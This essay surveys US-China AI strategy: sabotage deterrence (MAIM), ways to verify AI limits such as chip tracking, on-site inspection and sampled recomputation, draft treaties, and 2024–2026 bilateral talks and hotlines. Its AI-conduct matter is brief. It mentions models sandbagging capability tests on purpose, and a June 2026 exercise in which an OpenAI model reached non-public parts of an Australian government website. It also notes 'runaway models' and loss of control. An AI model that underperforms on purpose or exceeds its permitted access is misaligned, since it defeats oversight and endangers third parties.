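Spies and satellites can count data centres and chips more easily than they can detect improvements in algorithms. Jason Ross Arnold writes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials because much of its progress came from better algorithms. Arnold warns that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack needlessly, or might overlook a new kind of model and act too late.

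Each side would also know that the other might strike on bad information, which would give both a reason to strike first. Closer monitoring could reduce that risk, but a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the rival's technology too.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the inspections and regular talks they propose would improve visibility. They are right that their paper didn't create the temptation to attack. But preparing for sabotage adds further danger, because a state that secretly gains access to its rival's networks in advance may seem to be starting a war.

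Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-standing critic of superintelligence projects, points out that this is circular. A state can't credibly threaten to attack a project it can't observe, so it needs some of the transparency that inspections would provide before it can make the threat.

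### Where the red line would be

A nuclear launch is a single event, whereas AI takes over research gradually. A country could go from AI that writes some of the code to AI that runs most experiments without ever taking a step large enough to justify an attack. Strategists call this "salami slicing". Hendrycks suggests drawing the red line at thousands of AIs doing AI research entirely on their own, which he expects would take months to produce superintelligence. MIRI warns that this could be too fast for a rival to respond, and that a line so close to the danger leaves little room for error.

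Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could lead to a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. Small acts of sabotage could also show where a country's limits are.

Ambiguity about what would provoke an attack works better when both sides roughly agree on what would be outrageous. Crippling a country's power grid clearly would be, but automating research is an ordinary business goal that companies in both countries, including Z.ai, pursue openly. A government that wanted to treat automating research as grounds for attack would have to say so well in advance.

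### Copies, backups and delay

Software is hard to destroy. A developer can restore a damaged training run from a saved copy, move work to another data centre or rebuild the one it lost. MIRI therefore expects sabotage to delay a project but not stop it. In two tabletop exercises it describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, and AI development slowed on both sides but continued.

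Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, which come from fragile supply chains and sit in large, hot buildings that are difficult to put underground. Protecting all of this would take time and money that a competitor wants to spend on research. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, says that stealing a model can also restore the balance, because it narrows the gap between the two countries.

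The American lead is only three to eight months, so six months of disruption might erase it. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a closer race is more dangerous, so sabotage that slows only the leader could increase the risk of losing control. Delay makes the world safer mainly if both countries slow down. Stealing a model would leave both countries with a system that they might be unable to control.

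Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. This is true if the country gives up alone, but if its rival stops too, it gains protection from the rival's superintelligence, which it wouldn't have if its own project were sabotaged.

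### Whether a strike would start the war

An attack on American data centres could bring retaliation, perhaps even with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that the US nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and if American leaders expect this, China's threats of sabotage deter them less. The United States could also promise massive retaliation and harden its data centres.

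Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out a dangerous side effect of hardening AI projects. If the projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, and a state would have to choose between doing nothing and bombing its rival.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that escalating in gradual steps is less likely to lead to war than sudden panic. Small disruptions give governments time to negotiate, and a rival that ignores every warning reveals its intentions. This may be true of the milder steps, since the United States and China have tolerated each other's hacking for years. There is no comparable record for a missile strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country. Conflict might also break out before any such strike over Taiwan, where China could threaten the supply of chips.

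The proposal also conflicts with ordinary security. To keep projects vulnerable, a government would have to accept that foreign spies could reach its companies' best models. Criminals and terrorists might then reach them too, which is one of the dangers *Superintelligence Strategy* set out to prevent.

### How likely it is, and what could replace it

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimates the chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, will slow AI development by at least six months. The estimate takes the United States as the leader and has three parts:

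- a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence
- a 60% chance that, if so, China would take effective action against American projects
- a 60% chance that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war

Multiplying these three guesses gives about 25%. The result falls to 15% if all three are ten percentage points lower and rises to 39% if they are ten points higher. There is little evidence to improve the guesses, because covert sabotage would be hard to see from outside. In 2025 MIRI asked why there were no visible threats or attacks beyond export controls if the logic of MAIM already applied. One answer is that governments don't yet believe superintelligence is close.

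American strategists are also considering the opposite approach, deterring attacks on AI projects. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy a significant gap and recommends committing to respond to sabotage or the theft of model weights, for example with sanctions. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry resilient enough that an attack would achieve little.

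Resilience would protect both countries from reckless sabotage, but it would not reassure a government that believed its rival was about to build a superintelligence. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, therefore combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. Restraint is unlikely to reassure a rival that can't see it, so this approach also needs some form of inspection. MIRI would set the limits much earlier than Hendrycks and colleagues do, at advanced chip production or the concentration of chips in large data centres. Both are easier to observe than the moment AI begins to improve itself, but limits that early would also delay some of AI's benefits.

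## How limits on AI could be verified

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would need a way to check that the other was complying. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for this, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. Inspectors could use some of these tools today, but others exist only as designs or small pilots. Inspectors would need to see different things depending on what the agreement limits.

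### What an agreement could limit

A cap on training compute is the easiest limit to define. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as many operations and GPT-4 about 20 times as many. A country that broke the cap would get a stronger model than its rival. To detect a violation, inspectors would have to know where the chips are and whether they are training a new model or running an existing one.

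A ban on dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design a virus, would more directly target what people fear. A violator would have an ability that its rival had given up. Inspectors would have to test every powerful model, including those that companies use only internally, and then confirm that each company was running the model the inspectors had tested. A model might also perform badly on the tests on purpose. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), lists this "sandbagging" among the open problems in testing.

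Countries might also limit the pace of research, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. A country that broke the limit could keep the methods it discovered secret and use them later. Some of this work needs only a whiteboard, so inspectors would have to know what skilled researchers were working on. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would class companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic as high-risk organisations because of their expertise and resources.

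Limits on military uses are the hardest to check. If a rule required human approval for drone attacks, an army that secretly broke it could fire faster than an enemy that followed it. An inspector would have to see the software a drone was running when it fired, but its operators could change that software minutes after an inspection. Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 to keep humans in charge of military AI, but neither government has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

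Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that nobody could yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. They rated the prospects for verifying rules about AI weapons as "very limited" at the time and "limited" after the same effort.

### Two designs for a treaty

MIRI's draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. A council led by the United States and China would run the agreement. Countries would move their AI chips into monitored sites, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together anywhere else. The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes monitoring harder. Members could put sanctions on a country that refused to join and, if necessary, disrupt its AI projects. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead,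 that secrets could leak, and that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist.

*Plan A*, a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, allows much more development. The United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause development when AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume in 2040. All AI research is public, which makes it hard for a company to hide a breakthrough. Each country could also destroy the other's newest chips if the deal collapsed, an arrangement the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

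MIRI's research ban would slow the spread of better algorithms but would be difficult to enforce. Plan A instead keeps research open, which is easier to check, but a secret project could use everything that honest researchers published.

*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends steps that would keep either kind of treaty possible without halting anything now. Governments would track AI chips, keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places, and tell each other where their large data centres are.

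### Counting chips and following them from the factory

Most proposals begin with chips because few factories make them. TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory, follow it through packaging and sale, and later visit its data centre to check that it was still there. China would have to let foreign inspectors into SMIC's factories, and both countries would reveal how many chips they own and where they keep them.

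Inspectors could start counting new chips with existing technology, but finding old ones is harder. Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China has such a wide range that inspectors wouldn't know how many to look for. Scher and colleagues propose searching for them using sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence and tips from insiders.

Gaming chips are another gap. Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful ones are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. But Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* estimates that a violator would need 5 to 10% of all the computers in the world to build one frontier model, which is more than even the Chinese government could gather in secret.

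### Satellites and electricity

Governments can watch data centres by satellite without anyone's permission. They can also look for unusual electricity use, and spies may be able to obtain power companies' records. These methods are ready now, and they reveal little that a rival couldn't already find out. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI compute.

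Measuring a site's cooling equipment, as Epoch AI did at Huawei's Horinger campus, gives only a rough estimate of its compute. The top of Epoch's range was about four times the bottom. An analyst could use this method to spot a large undeclared data centre, but not to tell whether a declared one held 10,000 extra chips. A violator could also spread its chips over many small buildings or put them in a factory that already used a lot of power. Satellite images also can't show what the chips are computing.

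### Inspectors inside the companies

Choussat and Khoja, of the Center for AI Safety, think the best near-term method is "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work on site in each other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, question employees, and examine the hardware. Companies already keep most of these records for their own use. The inspectors could find the jobs that use the most compute and ask what they are for, which might expose an unapproved training run or a violation of a ban on AI-run research.

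The method needs no new technology, and it can check detailed rules that satellites can't. It would miss a secret project at an undeclared site, so Choussat and Khoja would combine it with chip counting.

Such inspections would also reveal nearly all of the companies' secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that Chinese spies could steal these anyway, but theft is risky and often incomplete, whereas inspectors would have continuous access, possibly including to work for the Pentagon. The US won't sell China its best chips, so it is unlikely to let Chinese officials read OpenAI's code unless it comes to fear losing control of AI more than losing its lead. Keeping military work in separate buildings would help, and Harack and colleagues recommend that governments start doing so now.

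### Interviews and whistleblowers

A secret programme needs staff, and any of them might reveal it. If 200 people worked on it and each had a 1% chance per year of telling a foreign government, the chance of at least one report would be 87% a year. If loyalty or fear cut each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of a report would fall to 18%. Fear would be a serious obstacle in China, where an employee who helped foreign inspectors could face a long prison sentence. A treaty could offer whistleblowers protection abroad, but their families might still be at risk.

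Interviews can uncover research plans that leave no trace in a data centre, but witnesses can lie or be mistaken, and they can give away secrets unrelated to the treaty. Harack and colleagues say that governments could set up such checks quickly but shouldn't rely on them alone.

### Chips that report their own work

Some leading AI chips already offer "confidential computing". The chip hides a program and its data from the operator, and can produce a signed statement of which program it ran, called an attestation. An inspector could use attestations to confirm that a data centre was running only approved models, without seeing the customers' data.

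Attestation depends on trusting the chip. China would worry about hidden flaws in Nvidia's chips and the United States about flaws in Huawei's, and nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Rival governments would therefore not yet rely on attestation in its current form. It is available for part of the world's compute, but older chips lack the feature, and Harack and colleagues expect new built-in monitors to take several years to design, produce and install.

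### Recomputing a random sample

An alternative is to attach simple monitoring devices to the cables around the chips. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, describes a system that works in four steps:

1. Devices on the network cables, called taps, copy the data going in and out of the servers.
2. They turn each record into a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. The inspectors receive the hashes and the owner keeps the records.
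3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random and ask for the matching records.
4. The owner feeds those records into a sealed set of computers on the site, which repeat the computation and report only whether it was what the owner had declared.

Inspectors can detect cheating by rechecking a small random sample of records. Suppose a company falsifies 1% of its records. If inspectors recheck 300 at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, whether there are a million records or a billion. If only 0.1% are false, they need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. Cankaya points out that a country trying to cheat in secret fails if inspectors catch it even once. But the country could first practise evading detection on a copy of the verification system.

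The taps would miss any computation that didn't pass through them, so guards and cameras would have to make sure nobody added a cable or swapped a device. Harmless errors would also cause false alarms. If the system checked a million computations a day and faults produced a mismatch in one in ten million, inspectors would get a false alarm about every ten days. Cankaya therefore wants the two countries to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch, so that a faulty memory chip doesn't end the treaty.

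The sealed computers handle real company data, so they could leak it. Harack and colleagues would put them in a neutral data centre that the countries build and guard together. Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to prove that a computation followed the rules without revealing its contents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) estimates that such a proof takes about 500,000 times as much computing as the original work. Proving only one computation in 50 million would add 1% to the total. However, existing methods don't hide the model's design, which companies regard as a trade secret.

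Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept a system that added less than 10% to the cost of the hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that focused work might produce monitoring devices of this kind in as little as several months. A year later, the devices were still at the pilot stage. The engineering firm Amodo was building a trial system around one rack of Nvidia H200s, and the start-up Lucid Computing was letting a government-funded team attack its monitors and publish the results, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

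The blogger David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that, for now, governments wanting to pause training would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let them turn the computers back on for permitted work, which would make a pause much cheaper.

### How many hidden chips would break a limit

An H100 running at 40% of its rated 16-bit speed does about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. Reaching MIRI's upper limit of 10²⁴ operations therefore takes about 29,000 chip-days. The table assumes that the chips work together without loss and bases their power use on the ratio at Horinger. Real H100s would need somewhat less power.

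| Undeclared H100s | Power, megawatts | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to match GPT-4 (2 × 10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.03 | 18 days | 5 years | 100 years |
| 100 | 0.2 | 3 days | 10 months | 16 years |
| 1,000 | 2 | 7 hours | 29 days | 19 months |
| 10,000 | 21 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 2 months |
| 100,000 | 210 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 6 days |

The limit of 16 chips helps enforce the draft treaty's upper threshold well, but not the lower one of 10²² operations, at which the treaty requires approval. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could pass that lower threshold in less than three weeks.

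The row with 1,000 chips may be the most worrying. At the price Scher and colleagues give, the chips would cost about $31 million, far less than the billions that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes a state might spend on cheating. They would use only about two megawatts, which could pass for the power use of a small factory. In four months they could do as much computation as went into DeepSeek's R1.

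But a hidden project would last much longer than its final training run. If intelligence agencies had a 5% chance each month of discovering the site, they would miss the 29-day run alone 95% of the time. If the project needed two years to collect chips, hire people and run experiments, they would have a 71% chance of discovering it.

China could perhaps hide far more than 1,000 chips. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes the AI Futures Project's estimate that a well-run Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That would be 22,000 to 308,000 of the 22 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025. Such a project could match the compute used to train GPT-4 in two days to four weeks. A training run 50 times as large would take between three months and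 more than three and a half years.

Inspectors probably couldn't enforce a cap of 10²⁴ against a determined great power. They would have a much better chance of keeping a secret project well behind the frontier, provided the hidden stock was near the bottom of that range.

### How long a verified pause could last

Roussel and colleagues' self-interested pause works only if each country trusts the other to keep it. Monitoring could create that trust, but only if it detected cheating early enough for the other country to respond.

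Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates how long inspectors would have to find cheating before the cheater caught up. In the model's main example, the weaker country is six months behind when both countries pause. If it started cheating immediately, it would need 12 months to catch up, because much of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as it gets closer. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project started after one year would catch up in 8.6 months, and one started after two years would catch up in 5.7 months. A rule that inspectors must find cheating within ten months would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

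Imperfect monitoring can deter cheating. In the model, a 32% chance of catching the weaker country in time is enough at the start of the pause, because a country that is caught ends up in a race it likes much less than the pause. If it cheated anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time, so a nervous government would want a higher chance of catching it.

In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. Several changes move the date:

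| Change to the example | Month after which the pause fails |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart its own programme | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |

A rival with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country in the example would pay for. The American advantage in chips might therefore make a pause easier to verify, but Beijing would have little reason to sign an agreement that made this advantage permanent.

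Gan chose the values that the two governments place on winning, cooperating and surviving, so the exact number of months in the results means little. The model also counts cheating as successful once the cheater passes the paused leader, although in the main example the leader would still finish first after restarting. The warning is sounder because it follows from the growth of compute. A pause that also limited the production of new chips would leave more time to respond, and a five-year pause like Plan A's would probably need such a limit or much cheaper monitoring.

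### Lessons from nuclear and chemical inspection

Past arms control suggests that rivals can accept intrusive checks. After the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1987 to destroy a whole class of missiles, the United States stationed inspectors outside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk to check what left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors could monitor a chip factory in a similar way, though chips would be harder to track than missiles because a single lorry can carry thousands of them.

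Inspecting only declared sites may miss cheating. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material and missed a secret programme to enrich uranium. The agency now checks that a country's declaration is both complete and correct. Verifying limits on AI would likewise mean looking for missing chips as well as inspecting known ones.

Chemicals are a closer comparison to AI than uranium is in one respect, because ordinary industry uses many of the substances that can go into weapons. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, but none has ever done so, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. A challenge is a public accusation, and the country that makes it looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. An AI treaty might do better to choose some sites at random,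 so that an inspection would not imply an accusation.

The 1972 treaty against biological weapons is the closest precedent to a ban on research, and also the weakest. It included no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining.

Rivals can also test their tools together before they have a treaty to verify. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and compared ways of measuring explosions. Similar cooperation may be starting for AI. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, discuss how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. They say the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

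### What sceptics say

Some critics doubt that China would keep an agreement. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that Beijing has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements and avoiding the obligations. If so, that is a good reason to insist on inspections, which matter most when the other side may cheat. But inspectors can only report a violation, so a country that catches its rival cheating must still be willing to respond, perhaps by restarting its own programme.

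Better algorithms are a more serious problem for any limit based on compute, as Kimi K2 Thinking's small training run suggests. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, an ability that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 4 × 10²¹ after five years. A treaty would have to lower its cap 243-fold to keep that ability out of reach, and 16 H100s could exceed the new cap in about a week.

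Scher and colleagues would adjust the thresholds over time and restrict research to slow the progress of algorithms. Limits on compute would also slow this progress, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. A violator with few chips could run only a few copies of its model, which would limit the damage. It is therefore plausible that compute limits would work for some years, but less clear that they would last for decades, because a long halt depends on controlling research, which is much harder to verify than chips.

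Harack and colleagues tried to answer such objections by assuming that algorithms would improve quickly, that developers could train a model across many small data centres, and that armies and spies would use AI for secret work that a treaty had to cover. They still concluded that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

One proposal for military data centres is to research monitored computers in shipping containers, which an army could move to secret locations after inspectors had checked them. The monitoring might show that a computer was running an approved model, but not whether an officer had followed the model's advice without thinking.

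The sceptics of verification are largely right about weapons themselves. Inspectors could count drones, as they counted missile launchers in the Cold War, but a count would not show whether a drone will wait for a human order or attack on its own, since the same drone can do both. A promise about how soldiers use such weapons would depend mostly on each army's discipline and on what its rival could learn by watching exercises and wars.

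## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The United States and China have signed no treaty on AI and accepted no inspections. Since 2024 their leaders have promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, to hold talks and to warn each other about serious AI incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classifies the latest of these promises as confidence-building measures, because they limit neither country's AI and have no means of enforcement or verification. According to Lawfare, governments often prefer such measures to treaties, partly because an American president can adopt them without asking Congress.

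### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to start government talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, in the only round held under Biden. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

The two presidents achieved more in Lima, Peru, that November. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made the nuclear statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle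 by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). China's official summary included the same point about nuclear weapons, Dawn reported.

The statement was easy to make because neither country was known to be planning to let AI launch nuclear weapons. It also covers only the final decision to launch, not the warnings and advice that lead up to it.

### Beijing, May 2026

AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, soon after Anthropic's Mythos exposed serious flaws in the software of banks and other companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

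The official accounts of the summit don't mention this protocol. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, farm goods and rare earths but not AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman did say the leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

### Washington, September 2026

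Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on September 20, during trade talks. American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the countries' first AI dialogue, apparently not counting their earlier talks in Geneva.

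Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own list of results. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue"; "super intelligence" is its new term for AI in general. The dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", according to the text in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The governments also agreed to create "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

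Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) has nearly the same sentences as the American text, but uses "AI" wherever the Americans wrote "SI", even though the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the new term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese list also includes a promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

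In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways to test advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary didn't list those subjects.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the governments have not said publicly who would staff the incident channel, what would trigger an alert or what either side should do after receiving one. Bessent and He, who negotiated the channel, work on economic policy and don't command the armed forces or the agencies that would investigate a hack.

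An incident in June 2026 shows how hard it may be to choose a threshold for reporting. During an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If the website had been Chinese, Washington would have had to decide whether an intrusion with no known damage was serious enough to report. It could have warned Beijing promptly only if OpenAI had first told US officials.

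Beijing would also have had to decide whether to believe the warning, since a government that had ordered a hack could use the channel to blame the hack on a runaway model. Evidence such as the model's activity logs would make an alert more convincing, but a company might not want to share those logs with China.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

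The Chinese account is vaguer. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control" (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). His words could cover weapons as well as loss of control, but they don't mention military decisions. Beijing may have accepted the pledge without publicising it, but it included the nuclear promise in its own summary in 2024, so its silence this time is a reason for caution.

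Bessent's wording is also ambiguous. His first phrase covers any military decision, but his second covers only major actions. A person could be "involved" by approving each strike, or just by choosing a type of target hours earlier. Under the looser reading, both armies could probably keep their existing policies.

| Date | Commitment | What it asks of the two governments | What remains unclear |
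|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Keep the final decision with people | Limits on AI in warning and targeting systems |
| May 2026 | Government talks on AI | Meet | Agenda and participants |
| September 2026 | AI (or "SI") Dialogue | Exchange views, with the next round due in November | Whether that round took place |
| September 2026 | Incident channel | Set up a way to send alerts | Staff, threshold and any duty to reply |
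| September 2026 | Military crisis memorandum | Conclude it "as soon as possible" | Text and date |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in military AI decisions | Keep people involved, by Bessent's account | Meaning of "involved" and "major" |

None of these commitments carries a penalty, and either government could drop any of them without breaking a treaty.

On the day they met in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also held the first three-way talks with Russia's Vladimir Putin, which touched on nuclear arms, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The main unresolved issues are tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. Bessent didn't mention any plans for AI there, but the leaders could use the meeting to settle how the incident channel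 will work.

### How earlier US-China hotlines worked in crises

The two countries already have several hotlines. They agreed on a telephone link between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008, and added a line for cybercrime in 2016. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) examines what happened when American officials tried to reach China in a crisis.

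| Year | Crisis | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bomb China's embassy in Belgrade | China's leader refuses President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide | China's foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledges American radio messages, then ignores them |
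| 2020 | Beijing fears an American attack before the US election | The top American general reassures his Chinese counterpart over the defence link |
| 2022 | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | The US defence secretary and top general can't reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | Beijing refuses the defence secretary's call |

Freeman and McFarland offer several explanations. Chinese leaders think hotlines make American forces bolder near China's coast, much as a seatbelt might encourage a driver to speed. They may also see a crisis as leverage, which they would lose by talking quickly. And Chinese officials can't answer until the top leaders have settled on a position, which may take days.

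The defence link did work in 2020, when Beijing feared an attack and wanted to know what Washington intended. The American ambassador's call in 2001 and the radio messages in 2016 didn't go through a hotline, so they provide little evidence of whether one would have worked.

An AI alert from Washington might resemble the 2020 call, since China would want to know that an intruder in its networks was an American company's runaway model. A Chinese alert seems less likely, because officials would have to admit a failure to a rival, and the model might do its damage before their leaders approved the message.

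### What the Soviet-American record suggests

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown that they couldn't communicate effectively (Miller 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*). During the crisis, one long letter from the Soviet leader took almost 12 hours to reach Washington and be decoded and translated.

The new line helped in June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, when Israel attacked the American spy ship Liberty. President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American jets were flying to the area to help the ship. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

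The hotline carried text because both sides wanted time to read a message carefully before replying. Freeman and McFarland discuss a similar US-China design proposed by Christian Ruhl, an expert on global risks. A junior Chinese official could confirm that a message had arrived without having to answer it, so the Americans would at least know someone had read it.

*Call Me Maybe*, a study written for philanthropists, finds little empirical evidence on whether hotlines prevent wars. Their effect is difficult to prove because rivals tend to use a hotline when both already want to avoid a war, so they might have found another way to talk. David Helvey, a former Pentagon official, points out in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* that a channel can also work well in tests and badly in a crisis. Officials need to already have the authority to respond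 when a crisis starts.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 may be a better model for AI than the hotline. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had spent years harassing each other at close range. The agreement banned specific dangerous acts, such as simulated attacks on the other side's ships, without limiting the size of either navy. Naval officers met every year to go through complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common, although Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in 1988.

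An AI version could ban particular acts too, such as letting AI agents probe the computers that control nuclear weapons. But a naval officer can see whose ship came too close, whereas investigators may need weeks to find out whose AI broke into a network and whether anyone ordered the break-in.

### Reasons to doubt both leaders

Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, just before meeting Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi then stood beside him and said people must keep AI under their control. Within days of the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, although his Treasury secretary was arranging talks about it.

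Bessent said in May that China wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that he didn't think there would be talks if China were leading. He wanted to write American practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world".

There are also reasons to doubt Xi. China trails the US in frontier models and chips, so limits on the US would help it catch up. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg. China's new World AI Cooperation Organization has 29 member countries but no major Western democracy, which makes it useful for winning influence in the developing world. NIPP goes further, arguing that Beijing favours arms control because it intends to cheat. US courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore it.

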